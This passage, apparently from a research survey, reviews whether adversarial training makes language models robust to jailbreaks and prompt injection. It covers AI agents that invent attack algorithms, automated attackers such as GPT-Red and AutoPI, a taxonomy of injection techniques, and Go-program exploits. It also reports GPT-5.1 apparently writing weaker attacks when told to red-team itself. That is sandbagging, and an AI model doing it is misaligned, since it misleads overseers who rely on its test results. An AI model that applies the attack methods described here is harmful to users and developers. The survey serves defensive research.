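The value of s was below 1 for every model size, so when the developer doubled spending on training, the attacker had to spend more to keep up, but less than twice as much. If s were 0.5, for instance, the developer would have to spend four times as much to make the attacker spend twice as much.

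This doesn't mean that attackers use less compute in total, because the developer trains the model once, while the attacker in these experiments had to work out a new attack for each piece of text. The exponent also doesn't account for model size. With the same training compute, larger models took more compute to attack, and if that trend continued, a large enough model would take more compute to attack than to defend. That is a large extrapolation from spam filters with at most 12 billion weights whose internals the attacker could see.

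Without adversarial training, larger models weren't reliably harder to fool. One spam filter was easier to fool than another a fiftieth of its size. Panfilov and colleagues found that more capable models are harder targets, but most of the models they studied had had safety training, which probably explains the difference. Howe and colleagues found that larger models need fewer examples to learn from such training, so greater capability may protect a model mainly by making its safety training work better.

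### Attackers that invent, and attackers that hold back

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defenses they examined. AI agents that write their own code have since weakened that conclusion. In *Claudini* (2026), agents such as Claude Code received more than 30 published attack methods and a program for scoring new ones. They wrote, tested and revised attack algorithms by themselves.

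The best new algorithm got past an OpenAI safety filter on 80% of test requests, compared with 48% for the best existing one. Another new algorithm reached 100% against the larger MetaSecAlign model, compared with 82% for the best existing method after automatic tuning. The agents had developed that algorithm on unrelated models and for a different task.

Most of the gains came from combining and tuning known methods, and the agents had few really new ideas. But Tramèr and colleagues had found that known tools were enough when someone adapted them to the defense, and agents can now do much of that work. The algorithms need access to a model's internals, so they mainly threaten models that people can download. *Claudini* argues that every new defense should survive this kind of attack before anyone trusts it. That seems a reasonable minimum for downloadable models, and a cautious one for models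 that outsiders can only send messages to.

In automated red teaming, the attacking model may refuse to write attacks. Kang and colleagues kept the explanations of failed attacks the same and changed only which session of the model wrote the next attack. When a separate session wrote it, 63.2% of attacks succeeded. When the session under attack wrote it, 46.2% succeeded, and the share of tasks with a refusal rose from 13.9% to 47.8%.

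Refusals didn't account for the whole difference. GPT-5.1, running in OpenAI's own agent software, refused only 3.6% of the time when it had to write attacks on itself, yet its success rate on direct requests for harm fell from 85.5% to 60.6%. It may have been writing deliberately weak attacks, although Kang and colleagues don't claim to know its motive.

A low attack success rate from an automated red team can therefore mean that the target is robust, or that the attacker did not use its full ability. Counting the attacker's refusals catches only part of the problem, as the GPT-5.1 result shows. Training the refusals away before the test, as Panfilov and colleagues did, is safer. It is also closer to what a determined attacker would do, since anyone can retrain a downloaded model the same way.

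## Does training on known attacks protect against new kinds of attack?

Adversarial training uses known attacks. If it stopped only those attacks, a simple text filter could do the same job for less money. Developers use it because they hope a model trained on a few thousand attacks will also resist attacks nobody has tried yet.

### What a model can learn from an attack

Suppose the museum trains its chatbot on 500 owl stories until it refuses them all. At least three rules would produce this result: refusing anything that mentions an owl, refusing all bedtime stories, or protecting the answers however a visitor asks for them.

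The chatbot scores perfectly on the 500 stories in all three cases, and training doesn't inherently favor the most general rule. It adjusts the chatbot's weights to reduce mistakes on the examples. Once the word "owl" is enough to avoid every mistake, the examples do little to make the chatbot learn anything more. The word is also easier to learn than the general rule, which requires the chatbot to work out whether a story gives an answer away.

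Testers can tell the rules apart with *held-out attacks*, which they keep out of training and use only for testing.

| Test | Chatbot that refuses owls | Chatbot that refuses bedtime stories | Chatbot that protects the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 500 training stories | passes | passes | passes |
| The same stories with a badger | fails | passes | passes |
| A fake quiz that asks for the answers | fails | fails | passes |
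| A harmless bedtime story about an owl | fails | fails | passes |

The harmless story is there because a chatbot that refuses everything would pass the other three tests. Making a model harder to attack often also makes it refuse harmless requests, which is called *over-refusal*.

If the 500 stories are rewordings of five, and the museum sets aside 50 at random for testing, nearly every test story will have close copies in the training set, so the test won't show whether the chatbot resists new techniques. To test that, the museum has to keep every example of a technique out of training. Even then, the test doesn't show what happens when someone studies the trained chatbot and looks for attacks that still work.

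### An early attempt at a filter that never fails

Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety group, tried adversarial training in 2022 on a deliberately narrow task. A language model continued snippets of fiction, and a classifier had to reject any continuation in which somebody got hurt. The team hoped to build a filter that never let an injury through, as practice for AI systems in which a single failure could be catastrophic. Contractors tried to write stories that would fool the classifier, and the team retrained it on the ones that did. Some contractors had a tool that showed which words most affected the classifier's output and suggested replacements.

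Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) report in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* that adversarial training roughly doubled the time contractors needed to find a failure, from 13 minutes to 26 with the tool and from 20 to 44 without it. The classifier did as well as before on ordinary stories. But people could still fool it in under an hour, and the team later acknowledged falling well short of its goal. The doubling applied only to the kinds of attack used in training, so it gives little indication of how long a new kind would have taken.

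### Protection weakens with distance

*TRACER* (2026), which trains models to resist indirect prompt injection, has a more graded test. The model answers questions using documents it looks up, some of which an attacker has tampered with. The training attacks come from three families: one replaces the correct reasoning with a false chain of steps, another plants a wrong answer labeled as verified, and the third tells the model outright to disregard its instructions.

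| Test attacks | ASR before training | ASR after training | Share of successes removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original templates | 65.5% | 6.1% | 91% |
| New wordings | 62.7% | 10.0% | 84% |
| Attacks adapted to the document channel | 68.8% | 18.1% | 74% |
| Attacks aimed at the trained behavior | 70.0% | 23.8% | 66% |

Much of the protection carried over. Even against attacks aimed at what the model had learned, training cut successes by two thirds. But a developer who replayed only the original templates would have measured a remaining attack success rate (ASR) about a quarter as high as in the toughest test. The test attacks were also only mildly new, since they came from the same three families as the training attacks.

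### When more attacks made a weaker model

A developer might try to protect a model against more kinds of attack by collecting more attacks. In November 2026, researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology published a test of this, which Zorz (2026) describes in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*. They used two automated attackers, *PISmith* (2026) and RL-Hammer, which each train a language model by rewarding it for successful injections. Each tool attacked a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. The researchers then trained a separate copy of Qwen3-4B on each tool's successful attacks and tested both copies with three attacks that neither had seen.

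| | PISmith | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| Practice tasks broken, out of 560 | 385 | 187 |
| Working attacks collected | 7,132 | 4,282 |
| Working attacks per broken task | 19 | 23 |
| Test tasks hijacked after training, under the worst of three new attacks | 19 of 40 | 11 of 40 |

PISmith broke twice as many tasks and collected far more attacks, yet the model trained on its collection was easier to hijack.

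The test was small: if each model had faced its own random set of 40 tasks, a gap of eight or more tasks would occur by chance about one time in ten even if the models were equally robust. The same pattern appeared in three of the team's four setups, but this is only mild support, since a fair coin lands heads at least three times in four tosses 31% of the time. The researchers also chose tasks on which simple attacks already worked against the untrained model, so the hijack rates don't estimate how often an agent would fail in ordinary use.

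The researchers partly blame repetition. An attack tool that finds a working trick, such as telling the agent it has already finished the user's task, tends to reuse that trick everywhere. Both tools have checks meant to encourage variety, but these measure differences in wording. RL-Hammer satisfied its check by changing capital letters and adding irrelevant text.

Repetition can't fully explain the result, because by the researchers' measure both collections soon stopped adding much variety. It remains unclear why the larger one did worse. The experiment gives reason to doubt that a vendor's count of successful attacks indicates how well its model is protected.

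An earlier paper from the same three universities, *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, reported a similar problem during the development of a defense called RETA. The team added RL-Hammer's attacks to a training set of fixed attacks for Qwen3-4B, but the new attacks clustered around two templates. After training, the attack success rate on an unseen family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

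That five-point rise concerns one family of attacks, and the paper's other results are more mixed. Averaged over the unseen fixed attacks, the ASR fell from 33.3% to 19.6%. So training on a narrow collection of attacks gave some uneven protection against attacks outside it, although at least one kind may have become more effective. The training also made the agent much worse at ordinary tasks. With no attack present, the share it completed fell from 61.9% to 49.5%.

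### Training on the rule itself

The RETA paper argues that most defenses are flawed because they check whether text looks like an injection, and the attacker controls how the text looks. A filter trained on commands, for example, may miss the same request phrased as a remark about what people agreed in a meeting. But the attacker can't change what the user asked for, so the paper trains the model to reason, before each action, about whether that action follows from the user's request.

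| Qwen3-4B | ASR, unseen fixed attacks | Hard cases hijacked by an adaptive search | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 33.3% | 23 of 40 | 61.9% |
| Trained on attacks | 19.6% | 16 of 40 | 49.5% |
| Trained on attacks, with reasoning about the task | 4.2% | 11 of 40 | 54.6% |

The model did better on every measure with the reasoning than with training on attacks alone, which suggests that it had learned something closer to the general rule. But the reasoning helped much less against the adaptive search than against fixed attacks. The search still hijacked the model in more than a quarter of the hard cases, so what the model had learned evidently did not always hold against an attacker that adapts.

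The full RETA defense also gives the attacking model an extra reward, while it gathers examples, for strategies that its earlier successes don't already explain. To test this reward, the team split the attacker's training into five phases, trained a new defender on the attacks from each phase, and tested each defender on an unseen family of attacks. With the reward, the attack success rate fell from 50% in the first phase to 20% in the last. Without it, the rate rose from 20% to 25%. The trends favor the reward, but the two runs finished only five points apart, and most of the improvement came from the rate having started much higher in the run with the reward.

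Across six adaptive attacks with 40 cases each, the finished defense had an average attack success rate of 2.9% on one model (seven of 240 cases) and 3.8% on another (nine of 240). These are very good results, but the team that built the defense also chose and ran the attacks. Earlier defenses with rates this low did badly when outsiders tested them.

The November study's own defense, PIPETTE, combines the same two ideas. Zorz reports that standard injections worked less than 0.5% of the time, while attackers who rewrote their injections over about 250 tries succeeded on up to four of the 40 hard tasks. The hardened Qwen3-4B completed slightly more ordinary tasks than the original (64.95% compared with 61.86%), so the protection did not come from giving up whenever something looked suspicious. The two papers come from the same universities and use the same small model and test bed, so the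 second isn't independent confirmation of the first.

### Counting techniques

A developer who wants varied training attacks needs some way to decide when two attacks are different. Differences in wording won't do, as RL-Hammer's capital letters showed. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, offer a classification of prompt injections called PIAtlas. It ignores what the attacker wants and how the text reaches the model, and looks only at how the text is built. Its six classes correspond to six things an attacker can manipulate:

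- the instruction itself, for example by emphasizing it or presenting it as an override
- its apparent source, for example by imitating the format of a system message
- how readable it is, for example by encoding it or switching languages
- the reasons to comply, such as urgency or a claim of authority
- the situation, for example by presenting the request as fiction
- the form of the reply, for example by demanding a format that leaves no room for refusal

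Researchers merged twenty public data sets into a collection of 444,498 attack instructions and labeled several thousand of them. Attacks usually combined several techniques from only a few of six classes. The standard tests for AI agents covered two to four of these classes. Attacks on a live defense in a public competition used fake sources, unreadable text and social pressure much more than attacks in the curated sets did. A developer who trains and tests on the curated sets could therefore miss the methods that attackers prefer.

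*Technique coverage* is the share of known kinds of attack for which a red team found at least one working example. Damianakis and Psounis built AutoPI (*AUTOPI*, 2026) to maximize it. For each scenario, a language model writes one injection for each of 132 sub-techniques, grouped into 34 techniques. When an injection fails, the same model, in a second role, diagnoses the failure, and the attacker tries up to three new versions in the same style. Including one standard attack at the start, AutoPI makes at most 529 attempts per scenario. They compared AutoPI with other recent attackers against Qwen3.6-35B, a larger and newer relative of the model in the RETA experiments.

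| Attacker | Techniques that worked, out of 34 | Scenarios broken at equal cost |
|---|---|---|
| AutoPI, trying every sub-technique | 31 | 42.9% |
| AutoPI, rewriting one strong attack | 20 | 68.2% |
| PIMiner | 22 | 57.3% |
| Climbing the Hill | 21 | 84.1% |

A third rival, AutoDojo, also found 21 techniques. Climbing the Hill broke about twice as many scenarios as the broad version of AutoPI, but more than 99% of its successes relied on a claim of authority. A developer who trained on those attacks would have hundreds of examples of that technique and few or none of many others. AutoPI, by contrast, broke one travel-booking scenario just by writing the whole instruction in French.

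AutoPI's lead in coverage is smaller than it looks. When Damianakis and Psounis compared equal samples of 98 successes, AutoPI covered 22.9 techniques on average and PIMiner 20.4. AutoPI also used PIAtlas as its checklist, and the scoring was based on the same classification. To guard against circularity, they had a language model label every attack with its source hidden, and they also measured variety without using PIAtlas. By that second measure, AutoPI led on the harder scenarios, but PIMiner matched or beat it over the whole set.

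More importantly, they measured AutoPI's attacks but did not train a model on them. They argue that wider coverage should produce a better training set, and the RETA results make this plausible.

A test that omits an attack technique can miss a model's worst weakness, so coverage also affects how robust the model appears. Damianakis and Psounis give an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in which an adaptive attacker had 150 attempts at each scenario against Gemini 3.8 Flash. The model resisted the attacker in 60% of scenarios when the attacker could use any technique, but in only 36% when the attacker could use only turn injection, which makes planted text look like a new turn in the conversation.

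The unrestricted attacker could use turn injection in all 150 attempts. It must have spent many of them on weaker ideas, or never found the best form of the technique. A red team can therefore still learn something by searching one technique at a time, even after a broad search has stopped finding much.

A developer who compares repairs by ASR alone can miss the same problem. Damianakis and Psounis cite results from another testing system, ASPIRE, in which the filter PIGuard lowered the ASR more than MELON or Spotlighting did. MELON, however, removed 18.8% of the distinct vulnerabilities, compared with 12.5% for PIGuard. All three defenses made attacks succeed less often, but none reduced the number of attack methods that worked.

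Google DeepMind now rewards its automated red team for finding new techniques instead of new wordings, and OpenAI checks whether GPT-Red, its automated attacker, is narrowing to rewordings of the same techniques. Some results suggest that broad training can work. In tests on Claude Haiku 5.5, a recent Anthropic model, the best attacker, AutoPI, broke 6 of 97 scenarios with hundreds of attempts at each, while a single well-known attack broke four. But AutoPI's six successes involved nine techniques from five of the six classes, so the remaining failures weren't all of one kind.

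### A lesson learned too narrowly

Training a model to resist attacks in one place can also leave it vulnerable to attacks elsewhere. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 5.5 to recognize injections in tool results, such as web pages and emails that the model fetches. Damianakis and Psounis, citing the company's account, report that early versions then became more likely to follow instructions hidden in text that a user had pasted into the conversation.

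Suppose a user pastes a suspicious email into the chat and asks for a summary. The email is as untrustworthy as it would be if the model had fetched it with a tool, but it arrives inside the user's message. A model that had learned to ignore instructions in tool results and follow instructions from the user would obey any instructions in the email. We are guessing that the model learned this rule, but the guess fits the behavior.

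Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the released model shows why standard tests might not reveal the problem. Opus 5.5 did about as well as its predecessor, Opus 5, or better on every prompt-injection test in the document, but the company warns that the model is more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions. The problem seems to have persisted after the early versions, since *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, Anthropic's guide for developers, lists obeying instructions in pasted text among the behaviors they may encounter. The guide recommends marking such text, which leaves part of the fix to each developer who builds on the model.

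In the museum example, this is like the chatbot learning to resist owl stories only when they arrive by email. A held-out test with new wordings, or even new techniques, would have missed this weakness if every test attack had arrived by the same route.

### Are new jailbreaks really new?

If most new jailbreaks reuse old tactics, training a model on those tactics could prepare it for attacks that don't exist yet. Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, using attacks from 32 papers published between November 2022 and November 2024. They extracted 16,901 "skills", or descriptions of particular tactics, such as presenting a harmful request as academic research.

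They then compressed these into a "dictionary" of about 397 basic skills. The method, dictionary learning, first turns each description into a list of numbers, x, so that descriptions with similar meanings have similar numbers. It then looks for a smaller set of lists, v₁ to vₖ, that can be added together in different amounts to reproduce every x:

x ≈ a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₖvₖ

Most of the amounts a should be zero, so that each tactic is a mixture of only a few basic skills. The RETA team, which adapted the idea to prompt injection, chooses the v's and a's to minimize the following quantity, summed over all the descriptions:

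½ · ‖x − (a₁v₁ + … + aₖvₖ)‖² + α · (|a₁| + … + |aₖ|)

The first term penalizes inaccurate reconstructions, and the second penalizes mixtures that use many skills. A larger α produces simpler but less accurate mixtures.

Dabas and colleagues tested whether old skills could account for new attacks. They built a dictionary of basic skills from attacks published before August 15, 2024, and tried to explain later attacks with it. On average, five to seven skills were enough to describe a tactic from a later attack. As they added more of the earlier attacks to the dictionary, its score for explaining unseen tactics rose and then leveled off at about 4.3 to 4.4, on what appears to be a five-point scale. They take this as evidence that truly new tactics are becoming rare.

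They also used the idea to build a defense called ASCoT, which trains a model on many different combinations of skills. On two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Zephyr-7B, it reduced harmful replies to unseen attacks without greatly increasing over-refusal. The trained model resisted most families of attack better than OpenAI's o4-mini, with a similar rate of over-refusal. According to Damianakis and Psounis, robustness also improved when the training set covered more skills but stayed the same size. This is the most direct evidence in this area that variety itself helps.

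There are two reasons for caution about the dictionary. First, describing a tactic in terms of older ones is easier than resisting it, and with 397 flexible descriptions, a language model may find a reasonable match for almost anything. Second, there are about 80 billion ways to choose five skills from 397, so a model trained on some combinations still has to generalize to those it hasn't seen. ASCoT's results suggest that it can do this to some extent.

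The larger gap is that none of the test attacks could have been designed to defeat ASCoT. They came after the cutoff date, but all 32 papers had appeared by November 2024, and ASCoT dates from October 2025. Some automated attacks do adjust to the replies of whatever model they face, but ASCoT would face a harder test from a team that studied how it works and looked for the combinations it handles worst.

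Such a team might not need new skills, since Tramèr and colleagues defeated thirteen image defenses with familiar tools. Recombining old ideas can be enough to break a defense. Models trained with SecAlign on two simple kinds of injection seemed to resist stronger, unseen kinds, but adaptive attackers later broke its successor, MetaSecAlign.

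## Does a continuous cycle of attack and repair keep improving a model?

The attacks used to train a model were usually developed against an earlier version of it. Once the model resists them, a real attacker will try different ones. Some developers therefore include an attacker in the training process, so that each repair is followed by a new search for failures.

### Training as a two-player game

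The standard formula comes from work on image classifiers. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, described adversarial training as

min_θ E[ max_(δ∈S) L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is a picture, y is its correct label, and θ stands for the classifier's weights. L is the loss, a number that grows as the classifier gets worse at labeling the picture. The attacker chooses a change δ from a set S of allowed changes, such as small adjustments to each pixel, to make the loss as large as possible. The developer chooses weights that make this worst-case loss as small as possible, averaged (E) over all pictures.

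Training on a fixed list of attacks replaces S with the list. Those attacks may have been the worst ones for the old weights, but training changes the weights. Mądry and colleagues instead reran the attack throughout training against the current classifier. To check that the attack was finding close to the worst case, they started it from 100,000 random points around individual test pictures. It reached very similar losses each time, which suggests that a much better attack of the same type would be hard to find. Their classifier for small photographs labeled 46% of attacked pictures correctly. This was the defense that held up unusually well when Athalye and colleagues tried to break it, still scoring 47%.

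If the worst-case loss is close to zero, no attack in S can fool the classifier. But this guarantee doesn't cover attacks outside S, and it fails if the search missed the worst case. Both problems are bigger with language, because nobody can list every email a scammer might write, and another language model usually has to do the search and may do it badly.

### Going in circles and getting stuck

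Suppose visitors can hide a request for the treasure-hunt answers in a story, a quiz or a poem. The museum trains its chatbot to resist stories, so the attacker switches to quizzes. The museum trains it on quizzes, which overwrites what it had learned about stories. The attacker then moves to poems, and later back to stories. After thirty rounds, each repair has cut the attack success rate (ASR) for the disguise it targeted from 100% to zero, yet two of the three disguises still work.

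Keeping the old attacks in the training set prevents this if the chatbot can learn all three defenses at once. Three rounds are then enough, unless the attacker thinks of a fourth disguise.

The attacker can also get stuck on one kind of attack. If stories keep working, training that rewards success does little to make it try anything else, so the chatbot never practices against quizzes. Perez and colleagues' attacker had this problem, asking many questions about being invisible.

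Liu, Jiang and colleagues prove in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) that the defender is safe against every prompt if the game reaches a *Nash equilibrium*, a state in which neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. Suppose a refusal scores zero and a harmful answer scores below zero. The defender could refuse everything, so its equilibrium score is at least zero. The attacker already chooses the prompts on which the defender scores lowest, so no prompt can score below zero.

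The proof doesn't show that training will reach an equilibrium. "Safe" here means safe according to the automated judge that gives the scores. A defender that refuses everything also satisfies the theorem, so a usable system needs extra rewards for being helpful.

### Two small experiments with self-play

*Self-play* means training an attacking model and a defending model against each other at the same time. Liu and colleagues had one small model play both roles. As the attacker, it rewrote requests, half of them harmful and half harmless, and as the defender it answered them. The attacker scored points when the defender gave a harmful answer or refused a harmless request, so the defender couldn't win by refusing everything.

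They compared self-play with training on a fixed set of attacks. For the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, the ASR on four public collections of jailbreaks was:

| Test | Original model | Trained on fixed attacks | Trained by self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| WildGuardTest | 16.9% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
| HarmBench | 13.1% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
| DAN | 21.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% |

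Self-play did better on three tests and no better on the fourth. It also produced more varied attacks. When the attacker trained against a defender that never changed, 86.3% of its attacks used a single tactic. In self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30%.

The gains were smaller against an attacker that spreads its request over several messages, which the self-play attacker had never done. Its success rate fell from 76% to 66% against the largest model and from 88% to 80% against the middle-sized one.

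Liu and colleagues report that self-play cut the middle-sized model's ASR on DAN from 39.0% to 22.2%. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites another team's measurements of the same method, in which the ASR fell only from 39.3% to 36.6%. That team may have tested an earlier version.

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft used separate models for attack and defense and alternated between training each for ten steps. Their defender improved more, with the attack success rate falling from 85.9% to 21.2% on WildJailbreak and from 39.3% to 24.0% on DAN. But it also answered fewer harmless requests that looked suspicious (88.8%, down from 99.2%). A larger attacker produced a safer defender. Starting with an untrained attacker tended to produce a less safe defender. Deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing good ones, so the defender succeeds early and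 learns little.

But their attacker settled on a few ways of framing its requests, even though the defender kept changing. They tried two techniques to keep its attacks varied. One made the attacks slightly more diverse but was hard to tune, and the other stabilized the variety of words but didn't change the attacker's main strategy. They suspect that this narrow range of attacks is why DAN jailbreaks still worked about a quarter of the time.

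### OpenAI's GPT-Red

The largest published attempt is GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI described in July 2026. According to Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, a round of training for prompt injection goes roughly like this:

1. The training program picks an ordinary task, such as researching a question or fixing code, and one of several defending models.
2. It picks a place where an outsider could plausibly plant text, such as an email, part of a web page or a local file. It also gives GPT-Red a goal, such as stealing simulated private data or deleting a directory.
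3. GPT-Red usually sees the user's latest message and the original content of that email, page or file. It can try a limited number of attacks on the defender and sometimes sees everything the defender did in response. Then it submits one final attack.
4. Automated checks reject attacks that break the rules, for instance by changing something an outsider couldn't reach. GPT-Red gets no reward for these.
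5. The defender encounters the final attack in the middle of its task. GPT-Red gets a reward if the attack achieves its goal, and the defender gets one for ignoring the attack and finishing the task. Both models learn from the result.

In early runs with only one defender, the attacker, GPT-Red, often settled on a narrow class of attacks. The team therefore added many defenders with different strengths, so that GPT-Red had to find attacks suited to each. When an early version of GPT-Red trained against nine fixed defenders, the attacks it found for one did not always work on the others.

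GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5, and its training took about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. In smaller controlled experiments, Wallace and colleagues found that defenders trained against a learning attacker became more robust on held-out tests than those trained against a fixed one, even when the fixed attacker could try out its attacks first. Later versions of the attacker were better than earlier ones against almost every version of the defender, so the attacker didn't seem to be cycling through the same strategies.

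OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. Three results stand out:

- The team trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also kept some data sets and the whole field of coding tasks out of training. GPT-5.6 resisted more than 50% of attacks on each of these tests, and 89% on the best.
- GPT-Red attacked successive models in scenarios from the public contest that Dziemian and colleagues studied, which were not part of its training. Its ASR fell with each generation, to below 4% for GPT-5.6, without the extra protections that OpenAI adds around its models.
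- One family of attacks makes planted text look like the model's own earlier reasoning. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of these attacks and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%.

GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack that people had written for the contest, though this was a static test.

These are large improvements, and the first result is especially encouraging because it covers tasks that GPT-5.6 hadn't trained on. The third result can't show how much of the gain came from GPT-Red, because GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 are several versions apart and differ in many ways.

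The figure of 4% is an average over attempts, so it doesn't show how many scenarios a persistent attacker could break.

GPT-Red both supplied the training attacks and ran the test. It could adapt to GPT-5.6 by trying attacks and reading the results, which made the test much harder than replaying a fixed list of attacks. But any kind of attack that GPT-Red tends to miss would be absent from both the training and the test. Wallace and colleagues point out that people may find classes of attack that GPT-Red missed, even though it beat human red-teamers in the contest scenarios.

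Increasing model capability could also explain the falling ASR, since Panfilov and colleagues' curve predicts that a fixed attacker will do worse against more capable targets even if nobody repairs anything. OpenAI hopes for a "flywheel" in which each more robust model helps train a stronger attacker, which then helps train the next model. To show that this is happening, OpenAI would need to test each new model with a new attacker.

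GPT-Red had less training on images, on attacks spread over several messages, and on jailbreaks. In its prompt-injection training, it could alter only one tool response or a small set of files at a time. The team says robustness "remains far from solved".

### When Google attacked the repaired Gemini

In May 2025, Google DeepMind described a similar but looser cycle, in which automated attacks run continuously against past, current and upcoming versions of Gemini. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) explains how the company used attacks on Gemini 2.0 to train Gemini 2.5. The team collected thousands of successful injections, paired them with replies that ignored the injection and did what the user had asked, and trained the new model on the pairs. They also used reinforcement learning.

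They first tested Gemini 2.5 by replaying attacks designed for Gemini 2.0. The attack success rate (ASR) fell from 92% to 18%. Then they used three attack methods to search for new injections that worked on Gemini 2.5. In the scenarios below, the attacker tries to make the model reveal a user's passport number by sending an email or editing a calendar event.

| Attack method | Scenario | ASR on Gemini 2.0 | ASR on Gemini 2.5 |
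|---|---|---|---|
| Adding random text and keeping what helps | Email | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| | Calendar | 98.6% | 0% |
| One model writes attacks, another suggests improvements | Email | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| | Calendar | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Branching search through rewritten attacks | Email | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| | Calendar | 100% | 94.6% |

Training lowered the attack success rate by about 47 percentage points on average and nearly eliminated the random-text attacks. But the branching search still worked almost every time in the calendar scenario, and it needed only 2,160 queries to find its best attack, half as many as against Gemini 2.0. Shi and colleagues had included the email tool in the training data but not the calendar tool, which may explain some of the difference. They acknowledge that the replay test alone would have led them to overestimate the model's robustness.

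The results also depended on protections outside the training. Adding a prompt warning against exposing private information cut the branching search's ASR in the calendar scenario from 94.6% to 6.2%. The same warning had cut it to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0, so in this scenario the warning reduced ASR more than the adversarial training did. Shi and colleagues caution that the warning probably suits this simple scenario unusually well, and it could stop users from sharing their own information when they want to.

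Gemini 2.5 is now an old model, and Kurakin and colleagues found Gemini 4 Argon much harder to attack. The gap between 18% and 94.6% is still a good reason to run new attacks on every repaired model.

### Nine rounds of repair in Go

The strongest evidence against relying on this cycle comes from the board game Go. KataGo is an open-source program that normally plays far better than people. Researchers trained an attacking program that beat it in 97% of games, even though the attacker lost to amateurs. The attacker gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around a smaller group and then captures the ring, which KataGo wrongly evaluates as safe.

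Such a weakness should be easy to fix in Go. A player has only a few hundred possible moves each turn, the rules clearly determine who won, and a program can become harder to trick without playing worse in ordinary games. People can also teach a beginner to avoid the trap.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) put KataGo through nine rounds of repair. In each round, they trained KataGo on games it played against the latest attacker (18%) and against itself (the rest). They then trained the attacker to beat the repaired KataGo.

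Each repair worked against the attacks that KataGo had already trained on. The final version lost only a few percent of games against all the earlier attackers, as long as it searched at least a little before each move. It kept its old defenses because games from every earlier round were still in its training data.

But the ninth attacker, which had trained against this final version, won 42% of games even though KataGo examined about 65,000 positions before each move. KataGo needs only 64 to play at a superhuman level. The team then trained a separate attacker that had never played against the intermediate versions, using less than 5% of the computing power used to train KataGo. This attacker won 81% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% when KataGo examined 4,096.

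Nearly all of these attacks used the same weakness. The ring was sometimes longer, or the group inside it smaller, but a human player would see little difference. In a discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research, KataGo's developer confirmed that the separate attacker was still exploiting ring-shaped groups. After nine rounds, KataGo had apparently not learned the general rule, which an amateur can learn from a short explanation.

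KataGo's developer had suggested a reason in a comment on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. A simple method of judging whether stones are safe works in more than 99.9% of positions, so training does little to teach KataGo a more complicated method that also handles rings. The developer also blamed the type of neural network, which mainly processes neighboring parts of the board. Tseng and colleagues tested this second explanation by training a new program on a transformer, a design that can compare distant parts of the board directly. An attacker still beat it in 78% of games, so changing the network was not enough to fix the weakness.

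Meanwhile, KataGo's developer had been repairing the program through its official training, starting a small share of practice games from positions with rings. A new attacker beat the December 2023 version in 65% of games. The developer added positions from that attack to the training, and another attacker then won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, which was using much more search. The team also found a different attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. This attack won 91% of games against the December version with a moderate amount of search.

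An earlier exploit tricked KataGo into ending the game too soon. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers removed it with a manual patch. They could write a rule for when to end the game, but had no equally simple fix for ring-shaped groups.

### Why the results differ

GPT-5.6 did much better in its tests than KataGo did, possibly because a language model under attack can always stay safe simply by ignoring the planted text and carrying on with the user's task, whereas KataGo has to find the right move in each new position. A language model can also reason in words about who wrote an instruction, and developers can explain the rule to it, as Google's warning did, but KataGo has to work the rule out from examples.

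GPT-5.6 also trained on more varied attacks than KataGo did. GPT-Red faced many defenders across many kinds of task, while each version of KataGo learned mainly from one new attacker. Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program. The main obstacle was finding those attacks, since training the attackers over the nine rounds took 18 times as much computing power as training KataGo to resist them.

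But some of the difference probably comes from the tests. KataGo's old attackers could consult the current version of its network while choosing moves, much as GPT-Red could try out attacks on GPT-5.6. They still lost nearly every game against the final version, and the weakness became obvious only when the researchers trained the attackers further. Wallace and colleagues don't report doing this with the finished GPT-5.6, so its ASR of under 4% is more like KataGo's result against its old attackers than its result against the new ones. GPT-Red can change its plans much more flexibly than a Go attacker can, so it may have less to gain from further training, but researchers would have to train it further to find out how much less.

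### Telling convergence from an arms race

A cycle of attack and repair could make successful attacks steadily rarer, continue indefinitely as an arms race, or bring back old weaknesses as it fixes new ones. A developer can tell which is happening by saving every version of the attacker and defender and testing each attacker against each defender.

| Measurement | Convergence | Arms race | Going in circles |
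|---|---|---|---|
| Old attackers against the newest defender | Fail | Fail | Some succeed again |
| New attackers, trained with the same budget each round | Succeed less and less | Keep succeeding | Keep succeeding |
| Computing power needed to train a successful new attacker | Rises sharply | Rises slowly or not at all | Stays about the same |

Developers most often report the first measurement, which can't distinguish convergence from an arms race. Gemini 2.5 and the final KataGo both did well on it. The other two take more work, because someone has to train a new attacker for every version of the defender.

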